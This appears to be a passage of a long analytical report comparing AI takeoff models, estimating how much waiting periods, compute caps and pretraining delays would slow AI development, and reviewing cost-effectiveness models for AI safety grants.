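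Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r, from three fields of AI research. In two of the three, the 90% interval includes values below 1. Using the averages, they calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. Their average λ is 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Forethought uses a λ of 0.6, which would lengthen the time in Chan and Winter's calculation to about three years if r stayed the same.

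The calculation also leaves out computing power. The simplest way to include it is to multiply r by labour's share of the contribution to research, which Forethought takes to be a half. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then become 0.6 to 0.95, and progress slows in all three fields.

### Two answers from the same 27 observations

Multiplying by labour's share is correct only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is exactly 1. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of computing power. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of computing power caps the pace of research however many researchers there are.

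Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what explosive growth requires in each case. In the notation used above, their conditions are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β, so r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | λ times labour's share is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

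The last condition is very hard to meet. Once research input reaches its ceiling, growth can accelerate only if each discovery makes the next one easier. But then human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power uses 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It rests on the assumption that every firm buys the cheapest mix of labour and computing power that will do its research, so changes in the mix as prices change show how easily one replaces the other. The baseline version relates computing power per employee to the ratio of wages to the price of computing power. It gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and computing power are strong substitutes.

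The other version assumes that research needs experiments close in size to the largest training runs. As training runs grow, each such experiment needs more computing power, so this version divides research computing power by the computing power used for training. Adding training computing power to the regression as a variable lowers the estimate to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

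An invented case shows how one variable, the size of training runs, can reverse the answer. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and firms respond by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. This large shift towards the cheaper input implies an elasticity of 2. Now suppose training runs have also grown 100-fold, so that a near-frontier experiment needs 100 times as much computing power. At a tenth of the price, each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages, yet firms still run the same number per researcher, which implies an elasticity of zero.

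We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate, which counts in favour of the experiments version. But the baseline has better data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took the ratio from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied it to every firm and year. In the experiments version, training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, so the −0.10 depends only on how headcount moved with prices and training compute.

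The ratio of experiment computing to final training computing is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. An error of the same size in every year would not change either elasticity, but a shift in the ratio over the decade could distort both. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

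Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate falls from above 1 to 0.89 with a different method of calculating the price of computing power, although the margin of error includes 1. They still describe their results as qualitatively similar in every robustness test. Restricting the data to DeepMind, whose wage figures are the most reliable, does give similar estimates of 2.30 and −0.01.

### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

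Before this estimate existed, both sides had to rely on evidence from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's sceptical argument that, if experiments and insight are complements, software-driven acceleration can last only until computing power runs short. Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research, but noted that complements are common elsewhere. Its example was an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. It said the same value in AI research would stop an explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

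If labour and computing power have equal weight, the ceiling on the pace of research is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times today's pace, where σ is the elasticity. The middle column of this table shows the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour under the same production function.

| Elasticity | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
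| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | none |

With an elasticity of 0.7, the ceiling is lower than the eightfold boost at the start of Forethought's median simulation. Forethought's model assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, so none of its simulations has this kind of ceiling.

Forethought thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible. Unlimited expert labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every piece of code. Most of these options have no equivalent in a factory. Forethought also objects that economists measured these elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Longer-run estimates tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise, and fast-thinking AI might reorganise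 research in days. Forethought concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1.

It says this range makes little difference in the early stages of an explosion. The table suggests otherwise, since with a thousand times the labour, research goes three times as fast at a value of 1 as at 0.83. Overall, Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

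The two sides also disagree about which input is scarce. Forethought says it is experiments, and that more efficient algorithms let a company run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because the company uses the efficiency gains to train a more advanced AI. Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms have kept improving.

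That reply is weaker if the improvements depended on growing computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that a few innovations that work much better at large scale may account for much of the measured progress, and that earlier estimates mostly ignored this. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which AI's capability equals training compute multiplied by whichever is smaller, algorithm quality or training compute. If training compute is fixed, better algorithms eventually stop helping. They add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because computing power was growing, and might find other kinds if it stopped growing.

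### Research taste and new abilities

The AI Futures Model avoids part of this dispute by treating research effort as research taste multiplied by the rate at which a company can run experiments. That rate depends on coding labour and computing power, so a shortage of chips can limit the number of experiments while better taste keeps making each one more valuable.

Taste alone can sustain accelerating progress if it doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute. Lifland's inputs meet this condition in 38% of simulations. Many of the simulations that don't meet it still reach superintelligence quickly. The median simulation takes five years to go from the automated coder to superintelligence, while Lifland's own median forecast is about two years.

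Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equally good, so their data can't test this. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that AI progress would go six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. This suggests that quality matters a great deal, but the survey covers only the range of human ability. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) says that only some of the model's inputs are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

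*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates software gains that let a company run more AI on the same chips from those that let AI do tasks that previously only humans could do. Its model gives each kind of gain its own elasticity, whereas models with a single measure of software quality treat the two as interchangeable. Research tasks are complements in this model, so even a million copies of an AI that can't do one of them have to wait for humans to do it. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

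### Letting computing power grow

All these forecasts would change if economic output from AI also funded more chips. *GATE* (2025) presents Epoch AI's model, which links AI progress to the whole economy. In its central feedback loop, investment buys computing power, which lets AI automate more work, and the extra output funds more investment. Growth can therefore accelerate in GATE even if software progress can't sustain itself.

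Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* compares the model's default version with one that adds uncertainty among investors, difficulty in moving workers between jobs, and benefits from AI development that investors don't capture. Afterwards, Epoch AI thought explosive growth was possible in a wider range of scenarios than it had expected. It also warned that modellers who keep adding bottlenecks to make a model's forecasts less extreme may be forcing the result they want.

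GATE provides little information about takeoff after AI has automated research, because it focuses on the period before full automation. In the model, using more computing power for training mainly lets AI automate more tasks, so the computing power used for training drops to zero once AI can do them all. A real company would presumably keep training its AI to surpass human ability.

### What 2026 measurements add

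Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid choosing a production function. They ask how much research productivity rises when AI becomes slightly more capable, which researchers could measure without knowing why it happens. Their measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Progress sustains itself if the following product is greater than 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained per unit of algorithmic progress

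They estimate the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. The third is about 6.5, so the middle term has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per index point, for AI progress to sustain itself. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's systems gained 16 points. The company's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out at 9% per point if AI gave no benefit at the start. That is below 15%, so on these figures AI progress does not yet sustain itself.

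The same 9% would be enough under another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. That raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2–4% per point, which falls short of either threshold. However, the calculation averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each point is growing, so the average may understate the current effect. Chan and colleagues, citing this work, judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

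Companies are using more AI in research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Such figures don't measure how much progress the extra AI labour produces. An experiment by METR, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, is more informative. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than the gains from human labour. If this holds for AI research in general, adding AI labour will help less than adding the same amount of human labour did in the past. However, the result for the agents comes from a single run on one narrow task.

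Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's estimate of substitution between labour and computing power inconclusive, and they list none newer. They propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare the results. Using AI labour in place of people would make this experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

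The managers' answers could distinguish between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity. If labour and computing power have equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 47% at an elasticity of 2.58 and not at all at zero. But the gain is 38% at 0.7 and 41% at 1, and no manager could reliably detect that difference, even though 0.7 implies a ceiling of five times today's pace and 1 implies no ceiling. An experiment could distinguish 0.7 from 1 only by changing the ratio of labour to computing power much more. With a thousand times the labour, which only AI could supply, the predicted speed-up is 4.5-fold at 0.7 and 32-fold at 1.

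## How well can a model tell what slowing AI development would achieve?

In 2026 forecasters began using takeoff models to judge proposals to slow down, or "pace", AI development. On 30 November Amodei proposed waiting periods for new AI systems and announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next system. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, until January, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. The day after Amodei's announcement, Lifland used the AI Futures Model to publish estimates of what these measures would achieve.

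Lifland estimated the delay to the full automation of AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Wait before new AI is used for research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
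|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The six-week pretraining delay does far less, postponing dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Larsen and Dean (2026) give the largest estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They roughly estimate that the intelligence explosion would be delayed by a year if, from January 2027, no company could use more than 15% of its computing power to make AI more capable. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

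Lifland describes the figures for the 60–90-day wait as highly uncertain medians of wide distributions. They also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI, whereas Amodei proposed it only for systems with significantly greater capabilities. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. Lifland's results agree with Gould and Bostock's, but this is no evidence that the equations are right, because both analyses used the same ones.

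### New algorithms need new training

The model that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 could not properly estimate the effect of a compute cut. It multiplied all the computing power a company had ever used for training by the efficiency of the company's latest algorithms, so a better algorithm immediately improved the company's AI, as if every past training run had used it.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed the model to simulate the training run. It now multiplies computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms in use when the company spends it. Suppose a company has built up 100 units of effective compute and adds 10 a month, and its researchers then find an algorithm twice as efficient. The old equation would raise its total to 200 at once, whereas under the new one the company adds 20 a month and takes five months to reach 200. If a regulator cuts its computing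 power to a tenth, it adds 2 a month and takes 50 months. Under the old equation the total would still have doubled at once, so a cut could slow the discovery of algorithms but not their use.

While working on AI 2040: Plan A, its proposal for an international slowdown, the AI Futures Project changed the model so that new algorithms no longer upgraded old training for free. This made takeoff somewhat slower in the model and very fast takeoffs less likely. It also made compute cuts look more effective. The project warns that the model may have similar omissions it hasn't thought of. Halstead allowed for some of these by hand, giving each simulation a 25% chance of having a minimum takeoff length of six months.

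### How six weeks become three days

A simplified calculation shows why a pretraining delay has so little effect in a model of this kind. It assumes that effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the rate in Kwa's model, and that the company does no training for six weeks.

In those six weeks effective compute would have grown by 34%, so at the end of the delay the company has about 26% less than it would have had. But because its researchers kept working and new chips kept arriving, each week of training after the delay adds more effective compute than a week before it did. Without the delay, effective compute would have grown 13-fold over the next year. The shortfall is only about 2% of that larger amount, which is less than three days of growth.

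The answer depends heavily on when the dangerous capability would have arrived. The same calculation gives 32 days if it was due immediately after the delay ended, and 10 days if it was due six months later.

The key assumption is that everything except training carries on as planned. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* estimates that final training runs use only about 10% of companies' research and development computing power, so a pause in training leaves most of the research unaffected. The calculation also treats training as one continuous process. If companies instead can't start one AI system until they have finished and studied the last, a six-week delay could push back every later system by six weeks. Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days would then be too low by a factor of more than ten.

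Amodei called the delay "substantial" for a different reason. According to ABC News, he compared it with the leads American AI companies have over one another, which are rarely more than a few months. A six-week delay can erase much of one company's lead while hardly changing when somebody builds a dangerous AI.

### What a waiting period costs

During a waiting period, researchers carry on with the best AI they are already allowed to use. If the new AI would double the pace of research, 60 days with the old one achieve as much as 30 days with the new one, so the wait costs 30 days. If the new AI would speed up research by only 10%, the wait costs about 5 days. These losses add up as one AI follows another. When improvements come in many small steps and the wait is short, the total is roughly

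delay = wait × ln(final pace of research / initial pace of research)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If AI makes research eight times faster between the start of the rule and superintelligence, a 60-day wait causes a delay of 125 days, which is almost exactly what Gould and Bostock found with the full model. If AI only doubles the pace, the delay is 42 days.

So the estimate for a waiting period mostly reflects how much AI is assumed to speed up research, which takeoff models disagree about. The formula also explains why the delays in the table grow from left to right, since AI has sped up research more by the later milestones.

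### A model without a software explosion

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite assumption about research. In their model, algorithms improve only through experiments, and only computing power limits the number of useful experiments. The main equations include neither human nor AI labour, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. This is a more extreme assumption than a low elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power.

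Their argument has three steps. The time horizon depends on effective compute. Ideas get harder to find, so over the long run the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. And since both the time horizon and computing power grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the link between effective compute and the horizon must be a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Together these give

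growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

where c is a constant. If computing power grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues then apply this rule to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress towards that level has to happen after the slowdown.

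They tested the power law on two families of open AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes of model trained with the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its computing power. They don't consider this evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seem to level off at the largest sizes. The test also doesn't cover the more contentious assumption that labour doesn't limit research.

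Later evidence has weakened that assumption. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, about half the 7 months in the trend Whitfill and colleagues used. Under their rule, computing power would have to be growing nearly twice as fast as before. METR guessed instead that, at Anthropic, most of the extra speed came from AI's own help, though part of the faster trend is due to METR's new tasks.

The projected dates are also outdated. A 50% horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 that doubles every 3.6 months reaches a working month (167 hours) in about September 2027. That is before the projected slowdown in computing power begins, so most of the four-year delay at 50% reliability would disappear even if the equations were correct.

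### Which conclusions hold in both models

Both sets of equations can be used to estimate the effect of the cap on computing power. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. Reducing that to 15% is a 4.3-fold cut. In the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, a permanent cut eventually delays the company by the time it needs to grow its computing power back. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the rate in Kwa's model, that delay is about 18 months, while Larsen and Dean estimate one year.

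The two models differ much more on waiting periods. If AI labour has no effect on the pace of research, the logarithm in the formula above is zero, and a wait of any length achieves nothing.

| Policy | AI Futures Model | Equations of Whitfill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities | about 12 months | about 18 months |
| 60-day wait before using new AI for research | about 4 months | none |
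| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | no lasting delay |

In both models, a lasting limit on computing power gains the most time, and a single pretraining delay gains very little. Both also imply that a 60-day wait would gain less time than Amodei hopes to gain from pacing. Gould and Bostock quote his argument that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. They estimate that a 60-day wait would gain 126 days, and the true figure would have to be nearly three times that to reach a year. If the AI Futures Model is right, gaining a year would require a wait of at least six months.

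The two models differ on both the number of months gained and the best time to act. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, slower growth in computing power slows AI whenever it happens. In the AI Futures Model, a software explosion could be over before a slowdown that begins in 2028 has any effect.

The policy that delays AI by the most months is also not necessarily the best, because it matters when the delay comes. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compared two policies. One requires companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and safety research, and the other lets them use only AI at least nine months old for research. Under the nine-month rule, AI improved faster at low levels of ability and more slowly at high levels. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late in takeoff, when the danger is greater and AI can help more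 with safety research. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps on research computing power as about as good as waiting periods like the nine-month rule, or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows progress at once and a waiting period does more in the long term.

A waiting period has no effect in one of the models, but that is only a weak argument against it. It has the most effect if AI greatly speeds up research, which is when a slowdown is most needed. Otherwise it slows research little, and the AI Futures Project suggests that sceptics of an intelligence explosion might accept it for that reason.

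Uncertainty about the starting forecast is larger than any of these effects. *AI Takeoff* (Bodkin 2026) presents a variant of the AI Futures Model that separates two research skills, predicting which small experiments will work at full scale and judging whether a measured gain has any real value. In this variant, with no policy in place, AI better than top experts at nearly everything arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve at the AI Futures Model's rate. It arrives 20 months later, in February 2029, if the second skill improves at a sixth of that rate, still with no policy.

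An estimate of how long a policy would delay AI can still be more reliable than the dates used to calculate it. The delay is the difference between the dates in two simulations, one with the policy and one without, so an error that shifts both dates equally cancels out. If the policy is a compute cap, a wrong assumption about computing power for experiments would not cancel out, because the cap slows AI development by limiting those experiments.

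### Rivals and safety research

Neither model includes the reactions of other countries. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American AI. On that estimate, a one-year delay would use up the whole lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that computing power is the more important advantage, and that because the United States leads by about nine to one, it might lose little by pacing. This argument would be weaker if China pooled its computing power and American companies didn't, or if export controls failed.

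The models also don't estimate how much the time gained would reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement, while Amodei expects a year or two to help a great deal. They disagree about how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which neither takeoff model includes.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who can take computing power for safety research either from customers or from capabilities research. In the model, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying AI. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%. The effect is nearly the same in both cases. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the period, H falls by about half each time.

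The 75% is an input to the model, and the AI Futures Project had earlier used the same figure only as an example. The halving depends on an assumption about how much safety knowledge extra computing power produces. Gan also finds that the best rule tested, which slows capabilities research as well, lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point. But the regulator in the model can delay each capability only up to a fixed limit, so this result is weak evidence about the many years of slowdown that Lifland wants.

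## How well can a model tell what a safety grant is worth?

The models of delay estimate how many days a policy gains but not what a day is worth, which a funder needs to know to choose between grants. Most intervention-value models for AI safety calculate that value in the same way. They assume that money pays for researchers' time and that research lowers the chance of a catastrophe, then multiply the reduction in that chance by the value of what the catastrophe would destroy.

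Suppose, with invented numbers, that $1 million buys five years of research, and that 10,000 years of research would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. A $1 million grant then lowers the chance of extinction by 5 in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 40,000 lives on average, at a cost of $25 per life. If the same one-point reduction takes a million years of research, the cost is $2,500 per life.

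Funders have data for the first link, since they know what researchers cost and can survey how many people on a course go into research. Nobody has measured the second link, how much a year of research lowers the chance of catastrophe. For the last link, governments have standard figures for the value of a living person's life, but the number of people who will live in the future is a guess. Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* describes a grant of $119,670 for a model of what extra money for AI safety achieves. The plan was to take some key numbers from existing work and ask experts for others.

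### Counting research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published models that cover only the first link. They measure programmes in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI withstand inputs designed to fool it). A professor's year counts as 10 and an engineer's or PhD student's as 0.1. Research on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in an AI) counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness.

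The model adds up these weighted years over each participant's career and subtracts the ones they would have produced without the programme. In CAIS's simplest example, $200,000 supports 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and those who do spend 58 years on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. That works out to 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 58 per $1 million.

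The full models also discount later work, mainly because CAIS values research a year from now 20% less than research today. This step includes smaller corrections for productivity and for people leaving AI research. The table gives the results before and after it.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs per $1m before discounting | QARYs per $1m after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, a 10-day programme for school students | $9m | 340 | 4.7 |
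| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 5,500 | 390 |
| Workshop at a leading conference | $110,000 | 47,000 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 394,000 | 29,000 |

By comparison, paying an exceptionally able scientist $500,000 to study trojans for a year scores 170.

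The social event comes out about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship. At about $15 a head, its budget covered roughly 350 people, many of them professors. CAIS assumed that the event shifted attendees' later research very slightly, by about as much in total as if two of the 350 had moved permanently from irrelevant work to research on trojans. A survey could easily miss an effect that small, and without that effect the event would be worth almost nothing. CAIS also warned that a social event can't grow the way a workshop can, so the figure is little help in deciding where to spend the next million dollars.

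Without discounting, the stipends look more than three times as good as the prize, but discounting makes them look slightly worse, because students do most of their research years later. CAIS discounts research by 20% a year on the grounds that new fields tend to grow exponentially, so early researchers have more influence on them. Others think the best safety research needs more advanced AI to study. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, one year of research today would be worth only 0.23 years done eight years from now, about when today's third-year undergraduates would finish a PhD. In CAIS's model it is worth six. The two views differ by a factor of 26 on the value of those students' work relative to research today. Among the student programmes, the university group ranks first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

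A constant discount rate is a structural choice, and it now looks like a poor one. At 20% a year, 64% of the total weight falls on research done more than two years from now. If AI automates AI research in 2027 or 2028, much of that human research might add little, and a constant rate can't represent such a sudden loss. The QARY also gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so it can't be used to compare a research grant with a campaign for a waiting period.

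CAIS presented the numbers as first guesses, most of which had received only a moment's thought. It had not discussed the numbers for Atlas with Atlas's main organisers. CAIS used the models to support its own decisions about programmes, but they do not seem to have become a standard tool. Trazzi (2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* for public estimates of what AI safety charities achieve. The researcher Michael Dickens replied that the only effort he knew of was a set of models that Nuño Sempere had built in 2021. Manifund, a funding platform, later published an analysis of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, but said in April 2026 that it had no others planned.

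### Projects that may backfire

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, built a cross-cause model that covers the other links. It compares projects to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) with work on global health and animal welfare, measuring all of them in years of healthy human life per $1,000.

For an existential-risk project, the user enters ranges for how much the project lowers the yearly risk, how likely it is to raise the risk instead, and how dangerous later periods will be. Other inputs are how fast humanity spreads to other star systems and how many people live in each. The project affects the risk for only a few decades. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws 150,000 sets of inputs and randomly determines whether a disaster happens in each. In most samples the project makes no difference, because no disaster happens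 or the project fails to stop it. In a few samples it saves humanity, which may then last for thousands of years, and in a few others it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

By default, the model assigns AI projects a significant chance of backfiring. Rethink Priorities found that when the simulation allows a long future, the estimated expected value switches between positive and negative from one run of 150,000 samples to the next, and stabilizes only after billions of samples.

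Suppose, for example, that a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction and half that chance of causing it. A simulation with 150,000 samples will contain, on average, 1.5 extinctions prevented and 0.75 caused. In about one run in five, the project will cause more extinctions than it prevents, purely by chance. With a billion samples, the averages are 10,000 and 5,000, so the simulation will almost certainly show a net benefit. More samples reduce this noise, but they can't correct a wrong assumption about the chance of backfiring. If the true chance is twice the assumed one, the project is as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it, and is therefore worth nothing.

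The result depends mostly on how long humanity lasts and how fast it expands into space. Other inputs, such as the value of each life, hardly affect it. Rethink Priorities also found that rare combinations of extreme inputs could account for a large part of the expected value. The result therefore depends on the limits the user sets for each input's range, often without evidence.

The model draws its inputs independently, which also has a large effect on the result. Rethink Priorities says the expected value could become massively negative, even if the range for each input stayed the same, if safety projects are most likely to backfire in the futures where humanity expands fastest.

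### Will the risk ever fall?

How long humanity lasts depends on what happens to existential risk after this century. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) shows how large this effect is, using a model simple enough to solve by hand.

Let every century be worth v and carry the same risk q of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − q)/q, which is worth 4 centuries if q is 20% and 999 if q is 0.1%. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving the century by fq. Survival is worth v/q, counting this century and everything after it. So the project gains

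fq × v/q = fv

The level of risk cancels out in estimating a grant's value. People who think the risk is higher see more to prevent now, but they also expect humanity to die out sooner afterwards, which leaves less to save.

Now suppose that the risk is q this century and falls to s in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v/s, and the project gains fqv/s. If f is 1%, q is 20% and s is 0.1%, the gain is 2v, which is 200 times the 0.01v gained if the risk stays at 20% forever. The constant-risk model can't produce a gain of 2v for any value of q, because even a project that removes all of this century's risk gains only v in that model.

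The dangerous period may last longer than a century. Thorstad's general formula gives these gains for the same 1% cut:

| Length of dangerous period (20% risk per century) | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.2v | 2v | 20v |
| 2 centuries | 0.16v | 1.6v | 16v |
| 5 centuries | 0.09v | 0.8v | 8v |
| 10 centuries | 0.04v | 0.3v | 2.7v |
| 20 centuries | 0.01v | 0.04v | 0.3v |

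If risk stays constant, reducing it gains little even when later centuries are worth more. For example, if value grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in a 20% risk gains only 4.5v.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far and so soon. People who think the risk is high today usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. He examines three reasons for optimism (growing wisdom, richer societies spending more on safety, and settling other planets) and finds none sufficient. He leaves out a fourth, that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing the other risks, because he considers it too large a subject for the paper. Many AI safety funders would consider this fourth reason the most important.

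Commenters in a forum discussion of *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* argue that constant risk is a stranger assumption than falling risk. They say that a larger population is harder to wipe out, and that engineers routinely cut failure rates by enormous factors when they have reason to. One commenter calls a constant risk of one in four or more per period an absurd pattern that hardly anything else in life follows. Thorstad answers that the risk must keep falling fast for a very long time, and that the best-known economic model of such a fall shows only that it happens if safety research lowers risk quickly enough.

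Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, gives a different kind of reply, that the hypothesis of falling risk can matter even if it is unlikely. In the worked example, someone who assigns a 1% chance to falling risk and 99% to constant risk should expect a gain of about 0.03v, three times the constant-risk figure. If the later risk is 0.01%, the same 1% chance raises the expected gain to 21 times the constant-risk figure.

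In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad objects that 1% is far from a cautious number here. For the hypothesis to hold, risk must be high now, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low for perhaps a million years. He adds that anyone can invent scenarios with huge stakes, and that most of them must have tiny probabilities because they contradict one another. Chappell replies in the comments that people can reasonably start from different views of what is plausible, and that Thorstad can't place the whole burden of proof on the other side.

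Thorstad is right that a small probability needs an argument as much as a large one does. But the required fall in risk is less extreme than it sounds. A commenter on Chappell's essay withdrew an objection after working out that the risk in century N only has to shrink in proportion to 1/N. If the risk is exactly 1/N from the second century on, the chance of surviving N centuries is also 1/N. If each century survived is worth v, the expected value is the sum of v/N over all centuries, which grows without limit even though the risk in the fiftieth century is still 2%. An infinite total is unrealistic because resources will run out, but it shows that a large expected value doesn't require a near-zero risk any time soon.

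This dispute matters most to a donor choosing between AI safety and a cause such as malaria nets. The factor q/s applies equally to every project that lowers this century's extinction risk, so it cancels out when a funder compares two of them. A funder who has already decided to spend on AI safety can therefore rank such grants without settling the dispute.

### How much to spend

Another way to avoid the dispute is to count only people alive today. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the far future.

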